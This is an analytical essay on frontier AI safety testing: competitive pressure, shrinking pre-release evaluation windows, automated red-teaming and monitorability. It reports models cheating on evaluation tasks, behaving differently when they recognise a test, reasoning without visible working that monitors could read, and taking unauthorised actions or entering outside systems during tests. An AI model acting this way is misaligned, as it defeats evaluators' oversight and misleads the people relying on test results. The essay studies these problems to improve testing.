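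OpenAI's experience gives some support to the idea that more capable models help safety research. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, because they followed instructions better and were easier to steer. It has since used AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in a model's work, and used its o1 model's reasoning abilities to improve that model's alignment. OpenAI believes greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, but says nobody has proved this yet.

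A leading company may also influence its rivals. OpenAI says that its safety framework helped inspire the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that 16 developers signed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the response as a rare moment of agreement between competing companies. The appeal would probably have carried less weight if it had come from someone without a frontier model.

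But a careful company that joins a race adds another competitor, which usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A newcomer could reduce the danger if it would let a rival win rather than cut its own precautions. However, a company that believes it must stay at the frontier has a reason never to let a rival win, and the more firmly it believes this, the more it will behave like the rivals it hoped to improve on.

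The need for money adds to the pressure. Anthropic could in theory study its models without selling them, but frontier models are very expensive to train, and its shareholders expect a return. Any company can also convince itself that it is more careful than its competitors.

The size of Anthropic's influence is largely guesswork, because nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done if it had never existed. Amodei's appeal suggests that Anthropic's example had not been enough. The company had been building frontier models for years by then, and its chief executive still thought that companies needed outside evaluators on their premises and shared limits on the rate of progress.

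### Who would take the lead instead

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. If somebody will build it anyway, a company that stops alone affects who builds it first and perhaps when, but doesn't prevent the risk. A less careful company may take its place. The Midas Project's complaint about Grok 4.5 gives reason to worry about this even within the United States.

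This argument is much stronger against a permanent halt than against a few more weeks of testing. A developer six months ahead of its nearest careless rival could test for an extra month and still be five months ahead. If it were only a few weeks ahead, it could lose the lead. Anyone who uses the argument against a particular delay therefore needs to say how large the lead is and what losing it would change. Losing the lead may change little for a consumer product, as Google's late start showed.

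The international version of this argument concerns China. OpenAI has warned that authoritarian countries could pull ahead of democratic ones if they make better use of AGI, and Bessent said the United States could not pause because of Chinese competition. The argument involves two separate claims, that Chinese developers would catch up and that they would be less careful if they did.

Until recently there was good reason to believe the second claim. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) compares Chinese companies' recent efforts with an earlier record in which safety reports were rare. The column cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Companies may have tested the other models without publishing a report, but outsiders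 had little way of knowing.

Thorbecke reports that several leading Chinese companies have since taken new steps:

| Company | Model | Safety step |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | Published an 81-page system card with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first major Chinese AI company to do so |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Commissioned an outside body to assess whether the model could escape human control |
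| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's hacking abilities |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | GLM 5.3 | Carried out security reviews, then released the model's weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship | Added new safeguards and kept the more powerful version closed |

The weights in Zhipu's case are the numbers its model learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and alter it, including removing its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. Reviews before release therefore matter more for an open-weight model than for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers and can correct later. For the same reason, Alibaba's decision to keep its more powerful version closed is a significant precaution.

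The Chinese government is moving in the same direction. In September it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which now includes the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for legislation covering AI systems from development onwards. A Shanghai safety laboratory with links to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that international cooperation will be needed to make self-improving AI systems safe.

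These steps weaken the claim that Chinese developers ignore safety, but they don't show that Chinese testing is as thorough as American testing. Thorbecke's column describes what the companies did but doesn't compare how long or how demanding their tests were, and most of the changes were only weeks old when it appeared. Thorbecke doubts that the trend will be enough, but adds that the Chinese government has its own reason to continue, since it has little desire for machines it can't control.

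There is less evidence on whether China would slow down if American companies did. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety at a summit in Shenzhen in late 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the official Chinese account was a single line about communication, security risks and human control. Amodei's proposal doesn't depend on immediate Chinese agreement. Companies in democratic countries would accept common limits, and their governments would seek a wider arrangement with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

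Competition with China is also a poor reason to neglect the harms of human-like design. The US government may fear falling behind in cyberattacks or automated research, but it loses no strategic advantage if an American company makes its companion chatbot less flattering or reminds users to take a break.

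## Has the time for safety testing fallen?

Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. The time allowed for testing has probably fallen since GPT-4, at least at OpenAI, but not steadily, and some testers had longer with later models. The evidence has large gaps. It covers few developers, relies partly on anonymous sources, and has no common measure of testing time.

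### What testers told reporters

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to test new models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also reported that some testers had less than a week. One person testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

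The complaints were also about what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests involve training a model further on custom data, often with outside experts, to see how dangerous it could become. The newspaper found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, instead of the model released to the public.

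OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. In these accounts OpenAI defends the faster schedule rather than denying it, which makes the central claim more credible. But outsiders can't tell how many of the eight people had only days, or which tests they were running.

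The figure for GPT-4 also came from the newspaper's sources. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is roughly consistent with that figure, since the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the release. The card does not give the length of time each expert could use the model.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints. Some testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model, and they could reach its usage limit before their time ran out. Axios did not report how many testers complained or which developers they meant.

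Testers have a reason to remain anonymous, because developers give them access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Testers with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter than those who had enough time for testing.

### What developers and evaluators have published

System cards and evaluators' reports sometimes state how long an outside evaluator had access to a model. The fullest collection of these figures is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The post includes only models with published figures, so it may not be typical of the industry.

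OpenAI confirmed the testing periods for GPT-4.5 and o3 in its system cards, and METR has published its schedule for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. The period for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a paper on what developers should give outside testers. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) described a case from September 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute ("UK institute" in the table) got no access to a Claude model before its release.

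| Model and release date | Who tested | Time before release | Source | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | About six months | TechBriefly | Began recruiting outside experts seven months before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen | Gave the period in its technical report |
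| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI staff | About a week | Employees' accounts to reporters | Outside red teamers had versions from early March |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen | None reported |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | miclchen | None reported |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI | Gave the period in its system card |
| o3, April 2025 | Unnamed staff and outside testers | Days | TechBriefly | Automated tests are faster; the balance is good |
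| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI | Gave the period in its system card |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | *Expanding External Access* | None reported |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen | None reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | A week or less | miclchen | Called it "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR | None reported |
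| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | miclchen | Gave the period in its system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | miclchen | Gave the period in its system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days | miclchen | Gave the period in its system card |
| Unnamed models, July 2026 | Unnamed testers | Days, where they once had weeks | Axios | None reported |
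| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | None | Ticong | No reason reported |

The six months for GPT-4 and the six days for o1-preview describe different people doing different work, so the table can't be read as a single trend. A fairer comparison would look at how long the same evaluator had to test different models from the same developer.

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to seven for GPT-4.5, 15 for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had about a week with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Both series are short, and testing time rose overall in METR's but fell in the UK institute's.

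The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic had let it test the previous version, Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, as Mythos 5 had been when the institute tested it. In August, Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. That might explain why the institute did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, but Ticong found no stated reason.

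The two accounts of o3 are also compatible. METR was one of several outside evaluators, and others may have started later. OpenAI gave outside evaluators early checkpoints as well as the versions it planned to launch, so a tester could have had weeks with an early version and only days with a final one. OpenAI put METR's testing period at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. The figures would agree if OpenAI counted working days, but OpenAI didn't say in its system card whether it did.

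Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. *Expanding External Access* found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than that. The closest was GPT-5, whose first version METR received exactly 20 working days before the release, although METR shared preliminary results on the 17th of those days. Every later period in the table is much shorter. A shorter period doesn't necessarily break the code, however, because the word "most" allows exceptions.

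The same number of days of testing may also achieve less than it used to. Testers need longer and harder tasks to find the limits of more capable models, and these tasks take more computing power. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max process up to 32 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each attempt at a task, the most it had ever allowed. If testers' access doesn't grow to match, they can test less thoroughly in the same time.

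Published figures aren't fully independent either. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR said this didn't change its conclusions, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information.

Evidence is scarcest for companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. In METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list that runs to November 2025, every evaluation done in partnership with a developer involves one of those two companies. Google appears in the table once, without an exact figure, and Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear at all. These three companies' tests may be longer or shorter than OpenAI's.

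### Whether automation makes up for the lost time

OpenAI's reply about automation is partly convincing. The company ran automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout GPT-4.5's training, repeated them on early checkpoints and ran a final set on the version it launched. METR had a checkpoint for seven days, but OpenAI's own tests may have started long before METR received it. The short period for outside testing therefore doesn't prove that the company did little testing.

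But many automated tests look for faults that people have already found. To test GPT-4.5, OpenAI relied more on existing collections of hostile prompts than on people attacking the model directly. One collection came from attacks on o3-mini, an earlier model, and another from attacks on a research tool. OpenAI argued that these prompts were still difficult enough to be informative, and GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers to only 51% of the prompts in the first collection and 46% in the second. Prompts written to defeat one model may still miss a weakness that only the new one has.

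Automated testing has since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models that read an answer and change their approach over several turns. In the tests with fixed prompts, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps to show whether Astra resists attacks in general or only the kind it was trained on. The reply about automation is therefore stronger for Astra than it was for o3.

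People still have to check the results of automated monitoring. METR used a model to look for cheating in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts at tasks. This saved METR's staff from reading hundreds of attempts, but when they read the 27 that the monitor flagged, they found that only 14 were real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half the time from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

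The reply also doesn't address much of what the testers complained about. Faster tests inside OpenAI don't help an outside group that needs time to build its own. Speed also wouldn't account for OpenAI limiting its special misuse tests to older models, if it did so. The news accounts don't include the number of days automation saved, so readers can't check whether it made up for the shorter schedule.

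OpenAI's other point, that checkpoints are nearly identical to final models, may be true in most cases. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a late change can still use up testing time:

- On 4 November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November it received another, and on 11 November OpenAI told it that this was the final one.
- On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
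- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected everything in its published report after the warning, except for some results for the early checkpoint. It nominally had two weeks, but only two days passed between the warning and the preliminary report.

A model can also be finished before its safeguards are. Transformer reported in April 2026 that the UK institute was unable to test properly whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. When this happens, the public gets a model whose safeguards the outside evaluator has not fully checked.

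### Where the wait has grown longer

Some of the most capable models have taken longer to reach the public. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a few partners for defensive work on computer security, planning to use what it learned when releasing later models. About two months later, it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. By then, Anthropic had done its own safety tests and red teaming and had outsiders attack the model, a company executive said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 also sent risky questions on subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model.

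OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days at the US government's request, but neither delay shows how many hours anyone spent looking for faults.

OpenAI has also moved some tests earlier. Before its staff could use Astra as a coding agent, the model had to pass new alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside evaluator Apollo Research, has argued for testing during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before it is released. If developers follow this advice, the testing done in the last few days before release will become a poorer measure of how much they test overall.

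Outside evaluators have gained deeper access in some cases. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called its GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI answered a checklist of questions that helped METR judge whether its results were misleading. For GPT-5.6, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. METR didn't publish how long it had this access.

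METR also thinks that more testing days alone would not settle some questions. For example, developers find and correct bad behaviour as they train each model, and this might teach later models to hide it better. To find out, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which pre-release tests don't normally provide. In March 2026 METR tried this by running an assessment inside a developer, the first of its kind for frontier AI according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

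### System cards that came late or never

Outsiders can't judge a testing period if the developer doesn't disclose it, and in 2025 several developers released important models without a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but didn't publish a card until April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

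A missing card doesn't mean that a company did no tests, and outsiders can still test a model once it is public. METR evaluated both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025, though neither is on its list of evaluations done with developers. But tests of a public model can't influence the decision to release it.

Reporting has improved since then, but not consistently. California's SB 53 now requires a transparency report at or before release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day it released the model, and Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview even though it was withholding that model from the public. But OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version, and the Midas Project's complaint about Grok 4.5 suggests that problems remain despite the legal requirement.

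A card that appears on time may still need correcting. OpenAI changed Astra's card on three days in September 2026. Six days after the release, it added to its account of the limits of its alignment tests. About two weeks later, it corrected some results on health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. People who relied on the card on the first day therefore had less accurate information.

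### Why more frequent releases don't prove shorter testing

Companies now release new models in quick succession. OpenAI released GPT-4o fourteen months after GPT-4, with one upgrade, GPT-4 Turbo, in between. The public releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were only eight weeks apart. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in just over four months.

A count of releases by year depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same system card, so the three could be counted as one release or three. METR's list of evaluation reports is a rough substitute, because it shows one evaluator's workload. METR published one report in 2023, three in 2024 and nine in 2025 by mid-November. Three of those nine concerned Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. The increase may partly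 reflect METR's own growth, so it doesn't measure how many models the industry released.

Launches also bunch together. The Center for AI Safety reported that GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the public in the same week of July 2026. The government's request had delayed OpenAI's release, so the timing was at least partly an accident, even though it looks like a race to the same date.

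Developers can release models more often without shortening safety tests, because they can test several models at once. For example, a company that tests each model for eight weeks can release one every four weeks if it starts testing the next model halfway through each test.

But the company would need more testers. If it has 12 and they all spend eight weeks on one model, that model gets 96 weeks of work. If they split those eight weeks between two models, each is still tested for eight weeks but gets only 48 weeks of work. Developers rarely publish the number of people who worked on their tests, so a company could make a cut like this without outsiders noticing.

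Small updates may also need less new testing. In November 2025, METR estimated how much OpenAI's models might improve over the following six months if the recent trend continued. Even in its pessimistic estimate, the models would succeed only half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 13.5 hours. METR thought a model would need to handle tasks of more than 20 hours to pose the catastrophic risks METR was studying. It concluded that new models in that period would be low-risk unless progress suddenly accelerated.

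One careful evaluation can therefore cover several later releases if the danger grows with ability and ability grows predictably. This doesn't work for human-like design, because an update can make a chatbot much more flattering without making it more capable. A developer would have to test for flattery after each update.

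## Does less testing time mean less safety?

Less testing time makes a chatbot less safe if testers would have found a serious fault in the lost days and the developer would then have fixed it. GPT-4's testing suggests that this can happen. Testers had six months with the model and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months, according to sources quoted by TechBriefly. Testers working at the same pace with only a few days would have missed those abilities.

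Two months isn't a minimum for every model, though. It isn't clear from the sources why those abilities took so long to find. GPT-4's testers probably had to work out many of their methods as they went, and later testers could start with those methods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed only hours to find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. How much a lost week matters depends on what testers could have done with it.

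### What testing time buys

If a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to ask. Testers call drawing out hidden abilities "elicitation". They reword the task, give the model better tools, repair a tool that broke halfway through and try again. This is slow, and a tester who stops early may wrongly report that the model lacks an ability.

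According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, outside evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They rely on public tests and familiar hostile prompts because they usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. With longer access they can do all three. They can also repeat a test often enough to rule out luck, which makes them less likely to overstate or miss a danger. These conclusions come from published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. A more direct test would be to give similar teams the same model with different deadlines and compare what they found.

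The paper treats time as only one part of an evaluator's access. Another is what the evaluator can do with the model. Many evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, and no one can try every possible prompt. An evaluator who can also train the model further on examples of a dangerous task gets a more reliable estimate of the worst the model could do, and could learn more in a week than in three weeks of prompting alone.

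Information from the developer also matters. METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, using ordinary access to the model and some facts from Anthropic, and finished its observations on 23 September. The following month it completed a broader assessment of automated research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it now refers readers there for its fuller view.

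Early access gives the developer more time to fix what testers find, but the model may change before release. METR's September observations, for example, concerned an early version of Mythos 5.2. *Expanding External Access* warns that a model can change significantly even within the 20 business days that the European Union's code considers appropriate for most tests. It would therefore make sense to give evaluators an early version for elicitation, which is slow, and the final version for a shorter set of checks.

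Developers also need time after testing to fix faults and check that the fixes work and haven't caused new problems. If an evaluator finds a serious fault the day before a planned launch, the company must delay the launch or release the model with a hurried fix. Two weeks of testing followed by two weeks of repairs may make a model safer than four weeks of testing that end on launch day.

### Limits that extra days would not remove

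The shared connections and usage limits that testers described to Axios can stretch a simple test over weeks. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 conversations with no failures. With a limit of 200 conversations an hour, the test would run day and night for just over six days. If three groups shared the connection equally, it would take almost 19 days. The developer could cut that back to about six days by tripling the limit, without moving the release date.

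Hard tests are also becoming more expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One frontier company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the test could then involve strangers' computers.

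Extra days of testing may achieve little without harder tests. In March 2026, METR had a limited period to test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that the model could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This was at the limit of what METR's method could measure. Going further would require harder tasks, and building those takes more than extra time with the model.

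Cheating caused even more uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how it treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Length of task Sol completes half the time |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 |
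| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities.

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short deadlines, limited access and expensive tests are all "downstream" of testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. This is plausible for deadlines and access, which the developer controls, but it explains less about cost, because a fully independent tester would still have to pay for unpublished flaws. Goodwill also affects what the public learns. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6, and METR warned the public not to treat that evaluation as robust formal oversight.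 A longer test under the same agreement would have the same weakness, because the developer would still have a say in what was published.

### Models that notice they are being tested

AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

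A model can recognise a test and still act just as it would have otherwise, so the 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs. Anthropic has looked for a closer link between awareness and behaviour by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures, which show that awareness of a test helped to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

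*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. The small experiment used a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

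Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

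Running the same test for more days would not fix either problem, because repetition reduces random error but not a bias that affects every run. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time in real use but only 7% of the time when it recognises a test, as Fable 5.2's figures would imply if its behaviour in the first condition matched real use. A tester would see about seven cases of cheating in 100 runs and about 700 in 10,000. The extra runs would make the tester much more confident in the 7% figure, even though the rate in real use is 34%.

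Extra time would help if testers used it to build more realistic tests, but they also need evidence from outside the tests. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which someone deliberately looks for bad behaviour.

Judging by what models write, awareness of being tested isn't rising steadily in every model. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. But a model may still notice tests without mentioning them. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while no earlier model it tested could solve problems that would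 take longer than about six minutes. The less a model needs to write down, the less testers can infer when it doesn't mention a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's findings, concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected.

### When the harm comes before the release

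Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues for testing models during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. His argument implies that the debate about testing time before release focuses partly on the wrong date.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Hobbhahn co-wrote, predicted that companies would use the most advanced AI systems internally before releasing them. If so, a model may be writing code and running experiments on a developer's own computers well before an outside evaluator sees it. Even if a final round of tests stops a bad release, it can't undo what the model has already done.

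METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes how a model could cause harm before release. Thieves could steal a model that its developer never meant to release, or employees could secretly misuse it. The model itself could pursue aims that nobody gave it, such as by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR compares pre-release testing with crash tests for cars, which suit a product that mainly endangers its users, but a powerful AI model can endanger other people while its developer is still working on it. METR therefore recommended that developers test models for dangerous abilities at least before staff use them widely.

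This argument became much less hypothetical in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered real outside systems during tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases involving Claude.

Hobbhahn's company could gain business from earlier testing, but others without that interest have reached similar conclusions. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

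Hurry can matter at this stage too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well, and that this explained their incidents. She was judging from outside the companies, but making tests secure does take time. After an incident in its own testing, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. The institute resumed most testing around the start of October, about two months after it reported the incident. A company afraid of losing its lead would find a pause like that hard to accept.

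Hobbhahn's claim is too broad if it covers every harm from chatbots. Criminals usually can't use a model until the developer releases it, and lonely teenagers can't become dependent on a companion chatbot before it is released. METR agrees that pre-release testing can prevent many harms and is probably necessary, though not sufficient. The time before release is still the important time to prevent harms that need a large audience, including nearly all the harms of human-like design.

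Delaying a release can also have a downside. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a tentative essay, argues that if a company holds back a model but keeps developing at the same speed, the gap between its internal models and those available to the public grows. This is a stronger objection to holding a model back for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, than to a few more weeks of tests. Testing earlier would avoid much of the problem, because evaluators could do the slow work while the developer was still training the model.

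### How long would be long enough?

Different harms need very different tests. The test lengths in this table are rough. Only the figure of 20 business days comes from a published code, and the others are based on how quickly each harm can appear.

| Harm | What would reveal it | Adequate length |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar jailbreaks | Automated attacks on the final version and its safeguards | Hours or days, after every update |
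| Flattery | The same work judged with and without a sign that the user wrote it, in short and long conversations | Days, after every update |
| Hidden dangerous abilities | Elicitation by experts with good tools and, ideally, the chance to train the model further | At least 20 business days after a large advance, plus time for repairs |
| Harm during development | Tests at intervals during training, then constant monitoring | From training onwards, with a full round before widespread use by staff |
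| Emotional dependence | A comparison of similar people using different versions | Two months or more, with a later follow-up |

Longer testing would help most with hidden abilities, because drawing them out takes so much trial and error. A minor update probably doesn't need the full 20 days. *Expanding External Access* suggests that basic access may be enough for minor updates, while a large jump in ability calls for deeper access and more information. Testing for flattery takes much less time, but somebody has to do it and act on the result, as OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows.

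Testing for emotional dependence is harder to speed up because dependence develops in people over time. A developer can run a month of automated tests in a day by using 30 times as many computers, but recruiting 60 people for one day each won't show what two months of daily conversation does to someone. The harm depends on habit, what the chatbot remembers and what the user gradually stops doing, such as seeing friends.

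In a good test, researchers would randomly assign adult volunteers to the new chatbot or to a less human-like version of it. Before, during and at the end of the study, they would measure loneliness, sleep, time with other people and failed attempts to cut down on chatbot use. They would measure these again some weeks later to see whether any problems lasted. They would also need to watch for distress and stop the study for anyone it was harming.

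The study would have to be large. If 2% of people became dependent on the less human-like version and 3% on the new one, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A difference this small would still matter for a chatbot with a billion users, since one percentage point would be 10 million people.

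OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to the public only eight weeks apart, so a two-month study of each model would take up all the time between releases. Developers could instead run long studies of particular features, such as memory or a warmer voice, and use short tests to check whether each update had changed the chatbot's manner. They could also release a new version to a random sample of users and keep everyone else on the old one for two months. This form of iterative deployment would provide a comparison group and cost far less than a separate trial, but the developer would have to keep most users on the old version while its rivals released new ones.

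## Do developers cut safety when they fall behind?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their safety promises depend more on what rivals do, but in 2026 both slowed work on their most capable models. Neither company was clearly behind at the time, so their conduct is imperfect evidence of whether developers cut safety to catch up. The most direct test so far is an experiment in which volunteers played a racing game for a few pounds.

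### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies competing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

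Players also earned more in each round by choosing unsafe development. If both chose safe development, each got 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe development, each got 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

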